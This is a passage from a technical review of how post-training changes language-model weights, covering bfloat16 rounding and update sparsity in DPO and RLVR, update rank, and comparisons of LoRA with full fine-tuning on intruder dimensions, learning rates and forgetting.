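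This is good evidence that freezing the unchanged weights does no harm, but weaker evidence that the second run rebuilt the same model. If the ordinary run left about as many weights unchanged as the released Tülu model, about 81 of the 94 percentage points are automatic, because those weights were frozen in one run and had not moved in the other. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also loose for this run. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and one epoch on about 271,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 2,100 steps. Since the rate rose and fell linearly, no weight could move much more than 0.0005, and most probably moved far less. Many of the trained weights must therefore also lie within 10⁻⁴ of their starting values. That share is the baseline for judging the 100% agreement.

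The tolerance also affects the main figures. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is practically a test for identical values.

| Model | Training | Unchanged within 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO (learns from answers labelled good or bad) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
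| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

DPO therefore changed 12.4% of the weights in the 70B model, not 4.8%. The ranking of the models also changes, so sparsity figures measured with different tolerances aren't comparable.

### How bfloat16 hides small changes

All the models in that study store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight.

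A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (0.0313), where neighbouring stored values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. It is stored as 0.02002, the nearest available value, and the next one up is 0.02014. The stored value changes only if training moves the weight past the midpoint between the two, about 0.00006 from 0.02002. At the peak learning rates of Olmo 3 7B Instruct (8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO), one Adam step is enough to change the stored value in SFT, but DPO needs about 61 steps in the same direction.

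| Weight | Gap between neighbouring values | SFT steps to change it (8 × 10⁻⁵) | DPO steps to change it (1 × 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 1 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 6 | 490 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 49 | 3,900 |

These step counts assume that the software accumulates the small steps. Most training software does this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and rounding it to bfloat16 for each calculation. If the software updates the bfloat16 weights directly, the weight in the example rounds back to 0.02002 after every DPO step and never moves. Even with a master copy, steps in varying directions partly cancel. If the directions were random, the DPO run would need about 3,700 (61²) steps to move the weight of 0.02 that far.

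The table may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues saw almost no change in the normalisation layers. Normalisation weights start pretraining at 1, so many are probably much larger than the typical entry of an attention or MLP matrix. A DPO run of about 2,000 steps at these rates can't change a stored weight of 1.5. The lack of visible change in those layers is therefore poor evidence that changing them wouldn't have lowered the DPO loss.

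Rounding distorts the norm as well. If training moves every weight near 0.02 by 0.00005, the norm measured from the saved checkpoint is zero. If it moves them by 0.00007, each saved weight changes by 0.00012, the full gap between adjacent stored values, and the measured norm is about 1.7 times too large. When most changes are smaller than one gap, neither the norm nor the sparsity measured from the saved weights is a good estimate for the changes the optimiser made.

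Several experiments confirm that rounding causes most of the visible sparsity in reinforcement learning updates. *RL's Razor* repeated its training in float32 and got models that performed identically but whose updates had no sparsity, though it didn't test DPO this way. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the same updates in several number formats while training a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with GRPO. Between one synchronisation of the weights and the next, 99.5% of the float32 master weights changed. After rounding, the share was 2.4% in float16 (which has three more digit bits than bfloat16), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

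Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared gradients with changes in the stored weights, again with GRPO. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. In the five models they examined, the median weight magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018, and at least 94.8% of the weights were too large to be changed by a typical single step at the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. These results count against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that most weights remain untouched throughout training.

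The 99% figure is for one step and isn't comparable with the 81.4% for Tülu 3, which covers a whole training stage. Sparsity falls as the two checkpoints get further apart in training, because changes accumulate.

### Learning rate, training length and optimiser

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that grows with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least about 0.4%, so only identical values count as unchanged. With a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal even though one is double the other.

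With this measure, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged in three models, and RLVR left 36% to 92% unchanged in twelve. None of these models was trained with DPO. The RLVR range extends well below the one Mukherjee and colleagues reported, and its lowest figures come from two long runs that started from a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate of an RLVR run so that changes otherwise lost to rounding would become large enough to register, the sparsity largely disappeared.

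Mukherjee and colleagues had instead attributed sparse updates to training data that resemble what the model would already write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged in Zephyr-7B-beta. But these models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A controlled experiment points to the learning rate instead. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on answers written by either the small model or the teacher. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed within 10⁻⁶ of their original values, and at 5 × 10⁻⁵ only 52% to 60% did. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers gave updates at least as sparse as training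 on the model's own. The method is neither DPO nor RLVR, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a fivefold difference in learning rate can shift sparsity by 30 percentage points with the data and loss unchanged, and the SFT and DPO rates in published recipes often differ by far more than fivefold.

Reinforcement learning runs use low learning rates partly out of necessity. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so usable RLVR runs stay in the range where most steps are too small to show up after rounding.

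Longer training also tends to leave fewer weights unchanged. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) followed an SFT run on a 1.5-billion-weight model and found 43% of the weights unchanged at step 400 and 29% at step 2,800. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that this share also declines gradually during PPO training. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern for DPO. When they reran DPO from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with batches of 32, which means many short steps, 63.3% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the released model, although other settings may also have differed.

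The optimiser also affects how many weights change and by how much. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lacks Adam's rescaling, so small gradients produce small steps. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD gave much sparser updates than Adam in reinforcement learning, with competitive performance.

Rounding can also change the course of training, not just what can be measured from a saved checkpoint. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) trained only the last k blocks of a model, using SFT, DPO and RLVR, and searched for the best learning rate at each k. With float32 master weights, the best rate was roughly proportional to 1/k, and with updates applied directly to bfloat16 weights, it was proportional to 1/√k. Going from one block to 16 therefore lowers the best rate about 16-fold in the first case and fourfold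 in the second.

Their explanation is that, without a master copy, halving the learning rate halves each step and also roughly halves the number of weights that change. The loss then falls about a quarter as much per step, instead of half as much. Since the same scaling appeared in SFT and DPO runs on models of 1 to 7 billion weights, the number format can affect a DPO run directly. Anyone comparing two runs should check whether both used float32 master weights.

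### Whether the same weights change each time

Rounding hides small changes, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it only partly explains the observed sparsity. They compared which weights changed in five RLVR models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the seven matrices of one block, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the changes were placed at random. The changed weights formed bands along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model biases updates towards particular regions, and that bfloat16 only makes this bias visible as sparsity.

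Mukherjee and colleagues found comparable overlap for DPO. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared 60.5% of their changed weights, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance.

Rounding alone should produce some of this regularity. All the runs start from the same weights, and small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily than large ones. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 90% chance of changing, the other half are large and have a 30% chance, and two runs are otherwise independent. The share that changes in both runs is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 45%, and the share that changes in at least one is 75%, so the overlap is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. If the same number of changes were spread at random, the overlap would be 0.43. Weight size by itself could therefore produce an overlap like the one Zhu and colleagues observed. They also find that RLVR changes small weights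 more often than chance, and they attribute this partly to rounding.

Their strongest test was to rotate or reorder parts of the attention matrices without changing the model's output. After training, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as proof that the pretrained geometry causes the bias. But rotation also changes the size of individual weights, and reordering moves them to different positions, so an explanation based on weight size predicts the same drop.

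Another experiment has the same ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues trained only the "principal weights", the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest singular directions, and the average mathematics score was 53.8. Training the other half gave 55.4, training mostly small weights (59% of the total) gave 56.7, and training everything gave 57.4. Principal weights tend to be large, so updates at a low learning rate are more likely to be rounded away in bfloat16, regardless of the geometry. Comparing float32 checkpoints, or measuring overlap only among weights of similar size, would separate the two explanations.

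Zhu and colleagues also compared the singular values and leading singular directions of whole matrices, which depend less on rounding. RLVR left them almost unchanged, while SFT shifted them clearly. In versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and with simple preference optimisation, the pattern resembled RLVR. This is the paper's most direct evidence about DPO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because a small enough weight change can't rotate the leading directions far under any objective. The theorem they cite bounds the sine of the rotation angle by the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between adjacent singular values of the original matrix. A comparison at equal ‖ΔW‖ would show whether DPO avoids those directions or just changes the weights less.

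### What almost full rank says

Rounding can turn a low-rank change into a full-rank one, so the 99.8% rank of the Tülu 3 DPO update does not rule out an underlying change that is low-rank, like a LoRA update. For example, training might change a 2 × 2 block of weights by (0.9, 0.6) in the first row and (0.6, 0.4) in the second, measured in gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 values. The second row is two thirds of the first, so the change has rank 1. Rounding each entry to a whole number of gaps gives (1, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank 2.

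In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rounding adds millions of such small errors. They have no common pattern, so together they span almost every direction. A LoRA adapter merged into bfloat16 weights can produce a nearly full-rank change for the same reason. Scattered changes have high rank even without rounding. If only 5% of the entries change, each row still has about 200 changed entries, and one row is very unlikely to be an exact combination of the others. *RL's Razor* found full-rank updates for every algorithm it tested, so exact rank doesn't distinguish the training methods either.

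Stable rank is more informative. It is the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by the square of its largest singular value. The 2 × 2 example from the first section, with squared singular values of 8 and 2, has an exact rank of 2 but a stable rank of 10/8 = 1.25. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,000.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the weights at random and keeps the changes that help. The evolution-strategies updates had stable ranks of 1,078 to 1,100, close to those of random noise. The GRPO updates were far more concentrated, with stable ranks between 60 and 103. The updates in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* were also far more concentrated than noise. The median stable rank rose from 15 to 28 in an SFT run as sparsity fell, and stayed between 6 and 7 in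 a run that trained the model on a teacher's scores of the model's own answers.

None of these figures is for DPO, but they show that an update can have almost full rank and still be dominated by a few directions, so the 99.8% figure rules out very little. Rounding also affects stable rank, because the rounding errors add to the total norm. A simple control is to shuffle the entries of ΔW at random, which preserves its norm and sparsity but destroys any pattern. Singular values well above the largest one in the shuffled matrix are unlikely to be noise.

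### What "DPO changes few weights" can mean

DPO left 76% of the stored weights in Tülu 3 8B and 88% of those in the 70B version exactly unchanged, but only 7% of those in Zephyr-7B-beta. In the Tülu models, DPO probably moved nearly all the weights, but most of the changes were too small to survive rounding in the saved file. The float32 experiments that established this effect used SFT and reinforcement learning, but the rounding works the same way for DPO, whose learning rates are often even lower.

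*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO updates should be sparse for a reason specific to DPO. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, so when both answers begin with the same words, the contributions from those tokens cancel. On 1,000 preference pairs, with models from 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries in a representative gradient difference were near zero, compared with 4–20% for the gradient of the preferred answer alone, which is what SFT uses.

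This is a real difference between the objectives, but it may not carry over to the weights. Under Adam, a weight with consistently small but nonzero gradients can still take steps close to the full learning rate. The cancellation is also exact only until the two answers diverge, because after that the same word has a different context. Comparing SFT and DPO runs with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, saved in float32, would show how the cancellation affects update sparsity.

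Someone who has only the released checkpoints can best measure the change by rounding both to bfloat16 if their formats differ, counting identical values, and converting to float32 before subtracting to compute the norm of the difference. Counting the changed weights separately for each range of magnitudes then helps check whether rounding explains the sparsity of the changes. If nearly all the small weights changed and almost none of the large ones did, rounding is enough to explain it. If weights of the same magnitude changed often in one matrix and rarely in another, training probably treated those matrices differently.

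## Comparing a LoRA update with a full fine-tuning update

One way to find out what a training stage did is to rerun it with something changed, such as part of the data. Rerunning it with full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory, because the hardware has to hold gradients and optimiser values for every weight. Thinking Machines' 2025 study *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than generating text. LoRA also needs only about two thirds as much arithmetic per step as full fine-tuning. A LoRA rerun is therefore more practical, and with the right settings it often reaches the same scores as full fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide to how full fine-tuning changed the weights.

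### The size of the updates

LoRA updates are often smaller than full fine-tuning updates, but the ratio depends too much on the settings for one figure to apply generally. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared two Qwen3 models after reinforcement learning and found that LoRA had changed the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning had. The table shows the size of the change in each part of the model, divided by the size of the original weights.

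| Part of the model | LoRA (32 billion weights, step 100) | Full fine-tuning (14 billion weights, step 200) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | 0.000146 | 0.001063 |
| Attention matrices | 0.000168 | 0.001140 |
| Output layer | 0 | 0.000456 |
| Embeddings | 0 | 0.000263 |
| Normalisation | 0 | 0.000005 |

Verma reports that LoRA changes the whole model by 0.000145% and full fine-tuning changes it by 0.001010%. The percent signs are probably a mistake, because the MLP and attention matrices hold most of the weights, so the total change can't be a hundred times smaller than the change in those matrices. Read as fractions, the figures are about 0.015% and 0.1%. Either way, the change from full fine-tuning is about seven times as large as the change from LoRA.

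The two runs also differ in model size and number of steps, and the LoRA run kept its frozen weights in a 4-bit format, so LoRA may not be the only cause of the sevenfold difference. The embeddings, output layer and normalisation show zero change because the LoRA run was configured without adapters on them.

No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. Verma takes this as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. But the typical weight in the full fine-tuning run moved by about 0.1% of that standard deviation, so only a weight that moved about ten times as far as usual would have passed the 1% threshold. The subnetwork idea also came from a different measurement, a count of the stored values that stayed the same.

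A comparison on a single model gives much larger ratios. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a test for small changes in models that companies serve online. To evaluate it, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct both fully and with LoRA, using one example per step and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The LoRA adapters had rank 8 and covered only the attention matrices.

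| Steps | Distance from the original, LoRA | Distance from the original, full | Ratio | Square root of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 | 55 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 | 37 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 | 16 |

These figures look like squared L2 distances, although Chauvin and colleagues label them L2 distances, which would make them the Frobenius norm of the change over the whole model. If the optimiser was Adam, one step of full fine-tuning moves a weight by about 10⁻⁶. An L2 distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ would then mean that only about 170 of the half-billion weights had moved. If the figure is a squared distance, about 13 million had moved, or 3%, which is plausible if bfloat16 rounded most of the steps away. If so, the last column is the correct ratio of norms.

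The paper attributes the gap to LoRA's limited rank. If LoRA finds roughly the best rank-8 approximation to the full update, its update must have a smaller norm. But the matrices have at most 896 singular values, so the best rank-8 approximation keeps at least 8/896 of the squared norm. The full update's norm can therefore be at most about 11 times as large, and the limited rank can't account for a ratio of 55, let alone 3,000.

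The shared learning rate probably matters more. B starts at zero, so after one step each entry of BA is the sum of eight products, each a 10⁻⁶ change in B times a small random entry of A. With the usual starting values for A, this moves a weight only about 5% as far as a step of full fine-tuning would. LoRA also left the MLPs and embeddings, which hold most of this model's weights, unchanged. The figures are for LoRA at a learning rate meant for full fine-tuning, which few people would use for LoRA.

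### Intruder dimensions

Two updates of the same size can still change a matrix in different ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often gives a matrix new leading directions, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never does. They count them like this:

1. Compute the SVD of the matrix before and after training.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the trained matrix, usually the top 10.
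3. Compare each one with every output direction of the original matrix, and note the largest absolute cosine.
4. If that cosine is below a threshold ε, count the direction as an intruder.
5. Repeat for every matrix and add up the counts.

An intruder can lie within the space that the original directions span. A direction that mixes all 4,096 original directions equally has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them, so it resembles none of them.

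The LLaMA2-7B models in this study had been trained on code or mathematics for an earlier paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). Intruders appeared in the LoRA models at every rank up to at least 256. The mathematics model with rank 2,048 had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. In RoBERTa-base, a small model fine-tuned on six text-classification tasks, intruders appeared consistently up to rank 16. An intruder usually starts with a small singular value and moves up the ranking as that value grows during training.

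We can't conclude from the RoBERTa runs that a high enough rank removes intruders, because α and the learning rate changed along with the rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate fixed, so the rank-64 run had a learning rate 64 times lower than the rank-1 run. In a separate experiment at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders. When they fixed α at 8 instead of increasing it with the rank, intruders appeared at every rank, including very high ones.

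They then tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. If that intruder has strength σ and directions u and v, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

so λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data. Some of the results:

| Model and task | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
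|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

The edit often recovered a quarter to a half of what the model had lost on general text, while only slightly reducing performance on the new task. At low ranks it could reduce that performance substantially, probably because a single direction then accounts for much of what the adapter has learned.

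As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank original directions of similar strength, and forgetting got worse. This shows that intruders differ from pretrained directions, but not that they cause more forgetting than the rest of the LoRA update, because shrinking any part of ΔW moves the model back towards its starting point. A better control would be to shrink the other directions of ΔW by the same total norm.

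Intruder dimensions also accumulate over several training runs. RoBERTa, trained on six tasks in turn with the adapter merged after each task and a new one started, gained new intruders from every task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full fine-tuning. Anyone who reproduces a whole pipeline of SFT, DPO and RLVR with a merged adapter at each stage could therefore end up with intruders from all three stages in the final model.

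### The strength at which a new direction takes over

Whether an update creates an intruder depends on how strong its leading direction is compared with the singular values already in the matrix. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derive the strength at which an intruder appears in each matrix from its pretrained weights alone.

A simple example starts with a large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2. We add θuvᵀ to it, where u and v are random unit vectors and θ is the strength of the addition.

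| Strength added (θ) | Largest singular value afterwards | Cosine between its output direction and u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

Below θ = 1, the addition makes no visible difference to the leading directions. Above 1, the largest singular value becomes θ + 1/θ, and its output direction turns towards u. An addition of strength 1.5 can therefore produce a direction stronger than existing directions of strength 2. This happens because the original matrix also acts on the input v, producing an output of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to u. The sum of the two outputs has length √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.80, and an input tilted slightly away from v gives an output of length 2.17.

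Real weight matrices aren't random, so Xie and Alanwar put their measured singular values into the same theory. For a square matrix with p singular values, the threshold is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. (The formula has an extra term for matrices that aren't square.) An intruder should appear once the adapter, scaled up or down by a factor s, reaches

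s* = θ̄ / (strongest singular value of (α/r)BA)

In the random example, φ(2) = 1, so θ̄ = 1. An adapter whose largest singular value is 0.5 has s* = 2, so it would have to double in strength to create an intruder. If the largest singular value is 1.5, s* = 0.67 and the adapter is already past the threshold.

To test the formula, they trained 18 adapters on seven models, scaled each adapter up and down, and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. But thresholds within one adapter tend to be similar, and assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold was within a factor of two for 83%, although that median is known only after the scans. Intruders also tended to appear at somewhat smaller scales than predicted. A version of the formula that averages two estimates of where the bulk of the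 singular values ends has stronger support. It was within a factor of two for 98% of the matrices, and for 99.7% in six adapters that other people had trained.

Intruders are common in LoRA models but not inevitable, and the thresholds explain why the same recipe can affect models so differently. With rank 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, in 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in none in OLMo 2 7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral lowered its share to 27% without reducing its accuracy in mathematics. It also reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text, from 4.71 to 1.12.

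Xie and Alanwar also tested whether crossing the threshold matters independently of the update's size. When they amplified Mistral's adapter only in the matrices they predicted to be past the threshold, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. Amplifying it in the other matrices by the same total norm raised perplexity to only 39. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed only about 1.5-fold, so the threshold clearly matters in Mistral, the most fragile model, but less clearly in the others. Limiting the adapter's strength in each matrix according to that matrix's threshold cut Mistral's forgetting by 62%. But a uniform reduction to the same average strength worked about as well, so much of the benefit probably came from making the update smaller.

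When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were fully fine-tuned on the same data, their updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively. The strongest new direction reached only 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. The paper's explanation is that LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change in a few directions.

Concentration probably explains only part of the difference in strength. One of their LoRA adapters for the same Qwen model had a median s* of 3.8, so its strongest direction was at more than a fifth of the threshold, over 40 times as strong as in the full update. Spreading a fixed norm evenly over 385 directions instead of one weakens the strongest direction by a factor of only √385, or about 20. The full update therefore probably also had a smaller norm than the LoRA update, the reverse of what Verma found.

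### When LoRA reaches the same scores

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either instruction data (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics) or continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and put LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. The table shows the highest percentage of test problems solved with rank-256 LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

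| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction data | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instruction data | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |

Rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on the instruction data, but the more common lower ranks fell short on code, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes over the data. In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. On the Tülu 2 instruction mixture, which is closer to the SFT stage of a general chat model, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge.

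Thinking Machines tested when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on the Tülu 3 instruction data and on a reasoning dataset, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately each time. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same loss curve. At lower ranks, the loss followed that curve at first but then decreased more slowly, and this slowdown came earlier the lower the rank. They concluded that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if it is applied to all the layers, especially the MLPs, and has enough trainable weights to store what the model learns from the data.

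A rough calculation shows that continued pretraining is harder for LoRA because there is more information to store. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B or OLMo 2 7B, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trainable weights. Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found models can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, storing all of a 103-million-token dataset would take a rank of about 20, while storing 20 billion tokens would take a rank of about 4,000, nearly the full rank of the matrices.

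These figures overestimate the capacity a model needs, because it can learn useful patterns without memorising every token. They still don't explain why rank 64 fell well short on code instructions, when rank 15 should have been enough for the 73 million tokens. The limit of 2 bits per weight applies to very long training, so an adapter may perform poorly long before it reaches that limit.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, and in these experiments even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. A reward of right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each provides at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. The study didn't test DPO, so it isn't clear how far this carries over. Each DPO pair also has just one preference label, but if another model wrote the answers, the trained model could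 also learn from their text.

Which matrices get adapters can matter more than the number of trainable weights. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLPs alone, though both had about 0.25 billion weights. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters brought no further benefit. Biderman and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain on code came from the MLPs.

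Thinking Machines offers a possible reason. Early in training, how much a step on one example changes the model's prediction on another depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. That dot product is a sum over all trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights tend to contribute the most to it. In OLMo 2 7B, the MLPs have about twice as many weights as the attention matrices, so a LoRA run restricted to attention leaves out most of the weights that would drive full fine-tuning. Nikolich and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention when they compared SFT and DPO.

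LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In a sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models, LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues had found about the same ratio. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

The product BA partly explains why LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. With rank 16, α = 32 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the first LoRA step moves each weight only about 7% as far as a full fine-tuning step at the same learning rate. Steps get more effective as B grows, which may be why very short runs seem to need a multiplier nearer 15. But step size can't explain everything. At rank 256 with the same α, the first step moves each weight less than 2% as far as a full fine-tuning step, yet the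 best learning rate is almost the same as at rank 16. Thinking Machines says it has no adequate theory for the factor of ten. One derivation gives a multiplier equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 in this example.

LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large. On a 10,000-example reasoning dataset, the gap between the two widened as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. A LoRA rerun that copies a large batch size from the original stage may learn less because of the batch size alone.

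### Learning and forgetting

Biderman and colleagues also claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. After instruction training on code, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 41.4% for full fine-tuning and 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. After instruction training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256.

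Biderman and colleagues found that, among models that had learned the same amount, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when trained on code but more when trained on mathematics. In experiments with RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods reached similar task accuracy, but that it forgot more at high learning rates.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning has the better trade-off between learning and forgetting once the comparison includes lower learning rates. Biderman and colleagues had used only the rate at which each method learned best. Liu and colleagues trained models with each method at a range of rates and plotted learning against forgetting for checkpoints saved during training. For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten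 less. When they kept only the best rate for learning, they reproduced the earlier result. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the learning rate is lowered.

The result depends on using the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which for most open models means a version of Adam. It also comes only from SFT experiments, on GPT-2-small (mathematics, general instructions and code) and Llama-2-7B (mathematics). Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on mathematics. Nobody has yet repeated the sweep for Llama-2-7B on code, where LoRA had looked better.

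A reinforcement learning experiment also favours LoRA, though with weaker controls. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition, with the model reasoning before it answered. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a LoRA version scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the loss to changes in the embeddings and output layer, which LoRA did not change. But the full run trained for twice as many steps, and the two runs used different number formats. Copying the original embeddings and output layer back into the fully fine-tuned model and repeating the test would show whether those layers were responsible.

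Learning rates can also determine which method scores better on the task. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-weight encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't generate it) to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds for each method. They decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay within two points of zero.

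| Learning rates | LoRA accuracy | Full accuracy | Full minus LoRA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset: LoRA 2 × 10⁻⁴, full 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Tuned: LoRA 5 × 10⁻⁵, full 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

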